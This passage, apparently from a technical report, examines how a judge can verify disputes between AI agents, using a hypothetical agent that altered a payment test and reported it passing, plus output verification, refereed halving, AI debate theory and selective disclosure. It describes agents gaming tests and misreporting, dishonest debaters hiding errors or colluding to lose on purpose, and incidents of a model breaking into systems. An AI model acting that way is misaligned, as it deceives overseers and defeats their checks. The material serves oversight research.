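A faithful rerun shows what the code does under the rerun's conditions, but not what happened the first time. If the payment test fails in the rerun, although the agent reported at event 398 that it passed, the agent may have lied. But the test may also be flaky, or the online tax service may have given a different rate that day. The harness may even have shown the agent a false result, as Dai and colleagues made one do in their experiment. The owner needs the logged result of the original test command to choose among these explanations.

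A rerun that matches the log makes the logged result more believable, but a forger who had run the code could have written the same result into a false log. A rerun also can't reveal the agent's reasons.

### Why a model's output varies

The accused agent is also a program, so a judge might want to give the model the same instructions and see whether it edits the test again. That is much harder than rerunning the payment code. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

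In practice, running a model again on the same prompt often produces a different output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

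The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal logits, it can change which one ranks higher. In an agent's run, one different token can lead to a different command, and everything after that may change.

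Thinking Machines wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test load that had previously taken 26.

Similar modes in widely used software don't always make runs repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference (running a model) deterministic if two runs with the same model, set-up, prompt and sampler state produce exactly the same logits at every position both reach. They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. They also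 used a computer proof checker to prove that its scheduling and memory management do not alter the logits.

A judge seldom has this much control over the accused model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting. Companies also change the models they host, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. Such experiments can provide evidence about motive, for example if the judge changes the instructions, but they don't reproduce the original run. One of the recorder's replay modes avoids this problem by rerunning the original command with the model's saved responses.

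### Checking which model produced a logged output

Sometimes the judge only needs to know whether the logged words came from the stated model. This matters if the accused says that the harness inserted a sentence, or if the operator may have switched to a cheaper model.

With deterministic inference, the method in *EigenAI* (2026) runs the model again and accepts the logged output only if every byte matches. This requires the same graphics driver, software versions and settings. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that EigenAI achieved an exact match every time on fixed types of chip. In that paper's own tests, agents that wrote code repeated their output exactly but prose varied, so its rule for prose accepts a character-match score as low as 0.10. But outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so an average output from the wrong model would pass.

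Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that allows for rounding differences. When the temperature is above zero, many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which the seed determines. A verifier passes the logged text through a trusted copy of the model, uses the same seed and calculates its own totals. If the verifier's highest total belongs to token v and the log contains token c, the score for that position is

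δ = z_v − z_c

The score δ is zero when the logged token is the same as the verifier's. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "passes", 7.30 for "passed" and 2.10 for "fails". If the log has "passed", δ is 0.01, which rounding could explain, but if it has "fails", δ is 5.21, which is far too large. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs, in which more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

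Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest from faulty outputs, and they limited false alarms to 1%. After 300 tokens, the check reached an AUC above 0.999 in detecting a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler compression took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one larger model on mixed types of chip, the standard version of the check could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the verifier's hardware matched the provider's.

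Their second method needs far fewer tokens. The provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values as it runs, and the verifier recalculates it. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any sentence, pass it through the right model and save a valid fingerprint. The check based on seeds is therefore better for a dispute over invented words.

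Both methods require the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which the leading companies mostly keep secret. For those models, only the company or an inspector with special access could run the check, and the judge would have to trust them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way round this. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. As the model runs, the company also commits to the logits behind each choice. If someone audits a request, the company supplies a mathematical proof that the output follows from those logits, along with the distance between those logits and the full-precision model's. Such proofs can be very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one general-purpose system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

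Short messages are a problem for the seed-based check as well. The check needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, and event 398 in the payment-test case is only five words long. The whole run would supply enough tokens, but a good average over the run doesn't show that every sentence is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and simulated bugs, but they didn't test an otherwise genuine log with one forged sentence. To find out whether the agent wrote those five words, the owner would do better to ask the model's provider for its stored copy of the message.

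## How many steps the judge must follow

If the provider's copy confirms that the agent wrote "The payment test now passes", the owner has settled one claim. A verdict depends on several claims, and the owner can get any of them wrong. Chain length is the number of separate steps the judge must accept to get from the artifacts to the verdict.

### Counting the steps in the payment-test case

Suppose the accuser charges that the agent made the test pass by altering it without permission, and then hid the change. The charge holds only if seven claims are all true.

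| Claim | With assertions only | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| The test expected $32.44 before the run | The accuser's word | Copy of the test file from before the run |
| The agent changed that total to $32.43 | The accuser's word | Event 212 |
| The test passes only because of the change | The accuser's word | A rerun of the original test |
| The agent reported that the test passes | The accuser's word | Event 398 |
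| The report doesn't mention the change | The accuser's word | Event 398 |
| The owner's request did not allow the change | The accuser's word | No artifact settles it |
| The agent left the change out in order to hide it | The accuser's word | No artifact settles it |

With assertions only, the owner has no artifact to start from and must accept all seven steps, a chain length of seven. Citations anchor five of those claims and reduce the chain length to two. Event 187 and the execution trace shorten the defence in the same way, leaving the owner two steps to accept: that the shop wants the rule in the programmer's comment, and that the tax office permits it.

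Each additional step is another chance for error. If the owner had a 95% chance of being right about each step, and the errors were independent, the chance of being right about all seven would be about 70%, compared with about 90% for two steps.

Chain length doesn't measure how much the owner has to read, or how hard the reading is. To remove five steps here, the owner opens four items: the old test file, event 212, the result of the rerun and event 398. Each takes a minute or two. If the agent had rewritten the tax code instead, event 212 might be a 600-line change that could take a programmer a day to read. A party can make its case look short by citing one very long item, so a judge should ask which lines matter.

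### Finding one wrong step among a million

Sometimes the whole dispute is about a long calculation. Suppose the shop runs a program over a year of orders to work out the tax it owes, and the accuser and the accused report different totals. The program takes 1,048,576 steps, which is too many for anyone to follow, but the owner doesn't need to follow them all to settle the dispute.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, considered a client with a weak computer who hands a calculation to several servers and trusts none of them. Their method guarantees the client the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. In a dispute between two AIs, the AIs take the place of the servers. The judge acts as referee, probably with the help of a small program. The method works like this:

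1. Both parties run the same program on the same data. Each sends the referee a hash of the final state, meaning everything in the machine's memory when the program stops. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, the referee asks both parties for a hash of the state halfway through.
3. If the halfway hashes match, the parties must have split in the second half of the calculation. If they differ, the parties had already split in the first half. The referee asks about the middle of whichever half contains the split.
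4. The referee keeps halving until a single step remains. The parties agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it.
5. The referee carries out that one step and rejects any party whose result is wrong.

Suppose the two runs match up to step 700,000 and differ from step 700,001 onwards. The search then goes as follows.

| Question | State the referee asks about | Hashes | Steps left to search |
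|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 524,288 | Same | 524,288 |
| 2 | After step 786,432 | Different | 262,144 |
| 3 | After step 655,360 | Same | 131,072 |
| 4 | After step 720,896 | Different | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | After step 700,002 | Different | 2 |
| 20 | After step 700,001 | Different | 1 |

Twenty halvings are enough because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. A calculation twice as long would need only one more question. The disputed step might be a single multiplication, which the owner could check on a pocket calculator. The prime-counting game from 2018 narrows a dispute in the same way, except that its debaters split up a sum instead of a program's execution.

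The machine's memory may be far too large to send to the referee. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe how the referee can check the disputed step without all of it. Each party arranges hashes of the memory in a tree, as some tamper-evident logs do, and the hash at the top represents the complete state. The referee needs only the few values that the step reads or changes, plus the hashes that connect each value to the top. For a memory of 1,048,576 values, that means 20 hashes per value. The referee carries out the step, recalculates the top hash and compares it with the one the party claimed. The parties' work grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the referee's grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the size of the memory.

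A small program from *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, illustrates how a referee can settle a dispute by checking one step. It defines H(x) = x + 1, G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and F(x) = G(x) + H(x). For x = 5, H(10) is 11, G(5) is 22, H(5) is 6 and F(5) is 28. Suppose an honest server records these values, but a dishonest one records G(5) as 23 and so reports that F(5) is 29. Their records agree up to H(10) = 11 and first differ at G(5). The referee only has to double 11 to see which server is wrong, and never calculates F(5).

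*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) builds halving into a cryptocurrency system that enforces contracts written as programs. The party asserting a result splits its claim in half, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. Each has a deadline for every move. The loser forfeits a deposit, which is split equally between the winner and the network that acts as referee. A similar penalty could discourage an accuser from challenging calculations it knows are right.

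For a run of 400 events, halving saves little time, because a program can search the whole log in a moment. Halving is most useful when each check takes a lot of computation, as in training a neural network. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to that case. Its referee first finds the training step at which two parties diverged, then the first operation within that step where they diverged, such as one matrix multiplication. Carrying out that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The parties save only some intermediate states as they train and recompute the stretches in dispute. With 20 saved states at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

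### What halving takes for granted

The program must be deterministic, or the referee may rule against an honest party because of a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues' software fixes the order of additions, as Thinking Machines' software did, but it does so across different kinds of chip. It made a Llama model with about a billion parameters around 60% slower to run or train. Mathematical proofs of correct execution would remove the need for a second party, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

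The parties must also agree on the starting state, which includes the program and its inputs. If the accuser starts from the shop's files as they were before the agent's run, and the accused starts from the files as they were afterwards, they disagree before the first step. The referee would need a trusted copy of the files to decide which starting state to use.

Finally, at least one party must be honest. If both report the same wrong total, the referee has no dispute to settle. If they report different wrong totals, the protocol exposes one of them and accepts the other's wrong answer, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming honesty is riskier when the accuser and the accused are copies of one model, because they might cooperate. An accuser could challenge a false result and then lose on purpose by disputing a half that is correct, so that the result appears to have passed a test.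 Kalodner and colleagues guard against this by discarding any challenged assertion, even when the party that made it wins.

Even if all three assumptions hold, halving can establish only what the program does, as with any rerun, and not which rounding rule it should follow. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea of two competing parties, one of them honest, to the question of how good a model is when the judge cannot see inside it, which is less about execution.

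### Judging a debate from a few bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate a judge has to read. They consider a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for each input of n bits. Two debaters who can see the input argue for opposite answers. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, counting both the input and the debaters' messages, in a debate that the honest side can always win.

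Their main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly. This class contains the PSPACE problems from the 2018 analysis, along with those that become solvable in the same way if the judge also has a table of advice, of polynomial length, for each input length. The theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Debate can therefore decide exactly the problems that a judge can decide after reading at most some fixed multiple of log n bits. All logarithms here are base 2.

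A more concrete result covers any function that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If a circuit for f has s gates, then

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater, Alice, write down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log s bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, which are Alice's values for the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If Bob names an AND gate for which Alice wrote inputs of 1 and 1 and an output of 0, the judge can see that she is wrong.

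The honest debater always wins this game. If Alice's work is correct, Bob has no faulty gate to name. If she defends a wrong answer, either she made an error at some gate or her final output contradicts her answer, because correct gates would have led to the right output. Bob can point to the error or the contradiction.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, because a function that depends on every bit of its input needs at least log n queries. But the theorem's formula allows more queries for larger circuits, such as 43 for a circuit with n² gates and an input of 1,048,576 bits. Choosing what to read at random barely reduces the number, because a judge with an error rate of at most one in three still needs at least log n − 3 queries.

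A bit in this theory is a single 0 or 1 in the messages or the input. The number of bits doesn't measure human effort. Twenty of the 23 bits in the example are the address of a gate, and a person can read an address such as "event 212" at a glance. The answer to "Did the request to fix the test allow the agent to change it?" is only one bit, but the owner might need an hour and a second opinion to supply it. A request in plain English has no equivalent of a gate's table, which gives the right output for every pair of inputs.

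The theory also doesn't count the debaters' work. Alice has to write a million values and Bob has to find the wrong one, but the theory assumes both have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether debates between real language models need so few queries, what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, and how questions to a human would change the total.

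### Flaws that nobody can locate

Disputes about an agent's work often involve reasons that no program can replay. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a debate working well. A coding AI submits a large change, and a reviewing AI says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input and defends the result. The reviewer objects that a library function in the trace doesn't behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The human then only has to look up which version it uses.

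This works because the reviewer knows where to look. Otherwise, a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of a 2020 account by Barnes. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it after tests of debate with human judges and debaters, and the researchers had no solution.

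Suppose the accused defends a rewritten payment system with an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%. The accuser may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because a customer has been overcharged, without knowing which step is wrong. The accused may not know either. If the owner asks for the faulty step, the accuser can't name one, just as it couldn't if the argument were sound, so the owner can't tell whether the argument is flawed.

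Making the accused write everything out may not help. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to produce in a form people can check. Debaters therefore break it into smaller claims and explore only a few of them, which lets a dishonest debater hide an error among the rest.

In a dispute over a recorded computation, the honest party has its own correct version of every intermediate state, so it can find the error by comparing hashes, without understanding the program. When the dispute is over a free-form explanation, the accuser probably reached its conclusion by a different route, so it has no corresponding step to compare with step 412 of the accused's argument. The accuser may also be slightly unsure of every step, in which case there is no point where agreement turns into disagreement, and repeatedly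 halving the argument can't locate the error.

This escape applies to how a program ran, not to whether it was the right program. If an agent's code contains a subtle bug, both parties will replay it correctly and get the same wrong result. Finding the bug is again a search for a hidden flaw, and models missed many of the planted changes in SilentSwap even when they could see the changed code.

### Making the prover find the weak point

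In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, an argument fails if it has a flaw that nobody can locate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then find a mistake in his estimates by choosing one and saying whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument.

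In the 1,000-step example, Bob could rate each step at 99.9%, which gives the conclusion a 37% chance of being true. To win, Alice would have to show that one of those ratings is clearly wrong, and she can't if she doesn't know where the flaw is. But she would have the same difficulty if the argument were sound, because proving that one step is 100% certain instead of 99.9% changes almost nothing.

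The protocol therefore favours arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one claim is given others. The corrected definition uses each claim's own probability. Under it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

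- An honest prover always wins if she can find a stable way to break up her claim and can solve the parts.
- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if the argument is unstable.

The second guarantee is an average over many questions, so it could fail in a particular dispute. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the strategy the prover has chosen. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that the case for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

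The protocol rejects some true arguments, so it matters which side must prove its case. An innocent system may lose if it has to prove that its work was safe and its defence is correct but delicate, whereas a correct but delicate accusation will fail if the accuser has to prove misconduct. The burden of proof in a court has a similar effect. Operators would have to decide which error they prefer.

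*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) extends the idea with a protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too much on a few parts, in which case she loses, or pick a part at random for further debate.

One of the paper's examples is a claim that holds if a majority of published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can choose one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of exposing a false statement. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false statement could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

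Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, puts a number on this. Call a set of parts sensitive if reversing all its answers would reverse Alice's conclusion. Give each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, and make the total over all the parts as small as possible. Then

ρ = min Σ tᵢ

With 66 supporting studies, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a sensitive set, whose total weight is at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

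In the payment-test charge, all seven claims must hold, so one error defeats the charge and ρ is 7. Once citations have settled five of them, ρ falls to 2. If three independent records are each enough to prove the edit, the conclusion is false only if all three records are. Then ρ is 1, and the owner needs to check only one record. The amount the owner must check therefore grows with the number of claims the charge depends on, however many records prove each one.

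If the debate goes through d levels, Bob's chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1/ρᵈ per run. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give him a 95% chance. Each run ends with a question to a human. The resulting 190 questions are far fewer than the 970,299 needed to explore all 99 parts at each of three levels, but many more than the 23 bits of the circuit example.

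Li, Xun and colleagues prove that this number of questions is close to the minimum. Any protocol that uses human judgment only through questions and answers needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. Their guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The guarantee still requires both sides to agree on how the parts combine, Alice to have a suitable way of dividing her claim, and the human to answer the final questions correctly.

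### Finding the right passage in a long session

In Li, Xun and colleagues' theory, Alice divides up the case. In a dispute over an agent's log, somebody must first find the relevant events. FeedbackTrace, part of the same benchmark as SilentSwap, tests how well models do that. Sun and colleagues built it from 100 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents and later objected to something the agent had decided. In an illustrative case, an agent's cleanup routine risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. For each session, a model receives the record up to the objection and must identify the disputed decision and cite the evidence for it.

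Each unit of evidence is either one paragraph of the agent's reply or one tool call with its result. For every decision, one or two units are enough to support all the relevant facts, but the sessions containing them average about 54,000 tokens.

Eight models cited at least one of the right units in 34% to 55% of sessions. With a tool that grouped related events, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Longer sessions were harder to search. Without the tool, three of the models averaged 66.7% in the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% in the longest third, where a typical session had about 86,000 tokens. The tool raised their average in the longest third by almost 11 percentage points.

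These scores may be somewhat low, since a model got no credit for citing a different unit that supported the same point. The chains also look short partly because Sun and colleagues chose decisions that one or two units could support and left out sessions with a second decision of the same kind. A dispute about a pattern of behaviour over several weeks would probably need more evidence. Even so, an accuser that finds the right two passages saves the owner most of the work, though it may never bring the charge if it misses them.

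### Opening statements and further rounds

Once an accuser has cited its evidence, a longer exchange might help the judge or only add to the reading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared full debates with a shorter version. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In full debates, the two sides then made two rounds of speeches. In the shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening.

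They tried five pairings of debaters and judges. In three of them, full debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing the proposer alone. Macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. One of those gains fell from 14 points to 7 with a simpler prompt. The improvement came almost entirely from the critic's opening. In these three pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

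The accuser in the payment test should therefore put its best evidence first. But the results don't justify denying the accused a reply. The judges in this study could see the whole problem and solution from the start, whereas the shop owner might learn of event 187 only when the accused cites it. Kenton and colleagues, who trained models through debate, had found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues didn't test training, and all their judges were models.

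Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairings, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after hearing only the proposer's full case, it had worked through the solution itself 82% of the time, compared with 31% after a full debate and 16% after the critic's opening alone. When it had heard a critic and didn't work through the solution, it mostly summarised what the critic had said, much as an owner might repeat the accuser's description of event 212 without opening it.

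## True evidence that misleads: selection, framing and partial checking

An owner who opens event 212 can still reach the wrong verdict, because a party can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose the accuser cites the edit at event 212 and the final report at event 398 but leaves out event 187, where the agent read the comment "round tax per item". A program that matches quotations against the record will pass everything the accuser wrote. The accused can also mislead by omission. If the agent had also opened, at event 190, a newer note warning that the comment was out of date, the accused could quote the comment accurately and never mention the note.

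Supporters of debate have an answer to this, which depends on three premises:

- Checks keep false items out of the debate.
- If one side leaves out something important, the opponent supplies it.
- The judge gives the remaining items their proper weight.

If all three conditions hold, the side the facts support has more evidence to cite, and the other side can't invent evidence to make up the difference. But the argument depends on all three, and each can fail. A checker can make mistakes, an opponent may not have the missing item, and a judge may be swayed by how a true fact is framed.

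### A few checks can be worse than none

A busy judge will check some claims and leave the rest unchecked. A 2026 experiment tested how well this works. The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of the politics and history of three invented continents, then 106 questions that each required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading power relative to its rival. The blockade had strengthened the trading power, because it forced that power to learn iron smelting while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

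Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge was either another copy of that model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It read the debate but not the description, though it could ask a checker about a limited number of the debaters' factual claims. The checker, also a copy of the 70B model, had the description and was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". There were three debates on each question, 318 in all.

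| Checks allowed | Debates the dishonest side won, 70B judge | Debates the dishonest side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | Not tested |

The larger judge got 6 of the 318 debates wrong with no checks and 30 wrong with two. The perfect score with 20 checks is encouraging but comes from only 39 debates. If the true error rate were 5%, a judge would still get all 39 right about one time in seven.

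The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the error came from the checker, which rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater that the judge had picked to check. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a body had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checker answered "no", which made a debater who was right about the payment look unreliable.

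About 80% of the smaller judge's mistakes had another cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. The shop owner could make the same mistake. If the accused says that all the shop's other tests pass, and a rerun confirms it, the owner may start to trust the accused on the payment test too, although the other tests have no bearing on it.

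A lookup in a log would avoid many of the checker's errors, since a program can compare a figure with a file more reliably than a model can interpret a page of prose. But a program would also fail on the iron penalty example. A search for the words "paid without dispute" would find nothing, and a hurried judge might conclude that nobody paid. Exact lookups also don't show whether the evidence is relevant.

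The design probably exaggerates the harm in two ways. First, the larger judge was already right 98% of the time without checks, perhaps because the dishonest arguments were weak enough to spot by their logic, so checking could lower its accuracy much more than raise it. Second, the debaters had finished before the judge chose what to check, so neither could point out that the checker was wrong or that a confirmed fact was irrelevant. But the design may also understate the harm, because nobody had trained the dishonest debater to plant true, irrelevant statements for the judge to confirm, which a system rewarded for winning might learn to do.

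People who search for misconduct can also stop at a partial check. When Anthropic searched for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, it first used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, partly so that it could disclose incidents quickly. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The three announced incidents were real, but verifying them would not have revealed the fourth.

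### What silence reveals

Economists have studied what happens when a party can't lie about its evidence but can withhold it. In 1981 Paul Milgrom argued that withholding should fail, because a sensible listener will assume the withheld evidence is unfavorable.

Suppose an operator holds a certified report of how many of four tests its agent failed. Any number from zero to four is equally likely, and the shop owner knows that the report exists. If the operator says nothing, the owner might guess the average, which is two failures. An operator whose agent failed none or one would then do better to publish. Once those operators publish, the silent ones have agents with two, three or four failures, and the average among them is three. An operator whose agent failed two should now publish as well, which raises the average to 3.5, so an operator whose agent failed three publishes too. In the end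 only an operator whose agent failed all four tests stays silent, and the owner can infer four failures from the silence.

The reasoning fails if the owner isn't sure that the report exists. Suppose half of all disputed runs contain something damaging, and the operator has a complete log of 60% of runs, whether damaging or not. Operators release the clean logs and claim not to have the damaging ones. Out of every 100 runs, 40 have no log, and 20 of those were damaging. Another 30 have a damaging log that the operator is hiding. The owner therefore receives no log for 70 runs, of which 50 were damaging. Not receiving a log raises the probability that a run was damaging from 50% to 71%, but the owner still can't distinguish an innocent operator without a log from a guilty one.

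| Share of runs with a complete log | Chance that a silent operator's run was damaging |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Hyun Song Shin analysed a two-sided version in 1994, in which the parties want opposite verdicts and the judge doesn't know how much evidence either has. In Shin's model, the burden of proof should fall on the party that is likely to be better informed. For AI agents, that is usually the operator, who decides what the harness logs. It would be unfair to hold the accused AI's silence against it when the operator never gave it the relevant logs.

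An opponent can repair much of the damage. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a judge who knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies can still reach fully correct conclusions with surprisingly little proof, if the judge knows that the speakers want different outcomes. The owner could, for instance, accept each claim unless the other side refutes it. An accused that says "no later instruction changed the rounding rule" would then lose as soon as the accuser produced the note at event 190.

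That rule works only if the accuser has the note. If the operator gave the accuser a list of commands without the contents of the files, the accuser can't refute the claim and the owner will accept it. Somebody with a reason to speak up has to know what evidence exists, even if the owner doesn't.

### Five witnesses and time to hear two

A judge may not have time to hear all the evidence, even when both sides know and can prove all of it. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) calculates how much accuracy the judge loses as a result. In its model, each of five aspects of a case is equally likely to support either side, which gives 32 possible cases. The side supported by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know all five aspects and can't misstate them, but the judge hears only two in total.

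The number of mistakes the judge makes depends on the hearing procedure. The table gives the smallest number possible under each procedure, assuming the judge uses the best decision rule for it.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two aspects and the other says nothing | 4 |
| Each debater presents one aspect, both at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents an aspect, then the other answers with one | 3 |

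The aspects are like witnesses, numbered 1 to 5. When only one debater speaks, the judge can put witnesses 1 and 2 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in another, and rule for the speaker only if the speaker presents two witnesses from the same group. A speaker with three or more witnesses always has two in one group, so a speaker who deserves to win never loses. The judge errs only when the speaker has exactly two witnesses and both are in the same group, which is true of four pairs.

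The figure of five for debaters who speak at the same time is an average, because in some cases each debater does best by choosing a witness at random. The wrong side then wins half the time.

Taking turns works better because the second debater can choose a witness that answers the first. *More on Glazer and Rubinstein on debates* (2011) lists the answers that defeat each opening under one of the best rules:

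| Witness the first debater cites | Answers that win for the second debater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A first debater who has only witnesses 1 and 2 wins wrongly by citing witness 1, because the only good answer is witness 2, who is also on that debater's side. The same happens with only witnesses 3 and 4. A first debater who has witnesses 1, 3 and 5 deserves to win but loses, because the opponent can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4. In every other case, the right debater wins.

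Under this rule, witness 4 is a winning answer to witness 3 or 5 but worthless against witness 1 or 2, although the testimony is equally true each time. A judge who only counted the witnesses on each side would always see one against one. The judge has to consider why a debater chose this reply when others might have been available, and two debaters who know the judge's rule will choose accordingly. Even with honest witnesses, a fully informed opponent and the best possible rule, about 9% of the verdicts are wrong. An owner with time to open all five items would not need a rule. In real disputes, some items matter far more than others, and nobody can write out the best rule in advance.

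### What the public version left out

AI companies now make selective disclosures of this kind to outside assessors and to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some material removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

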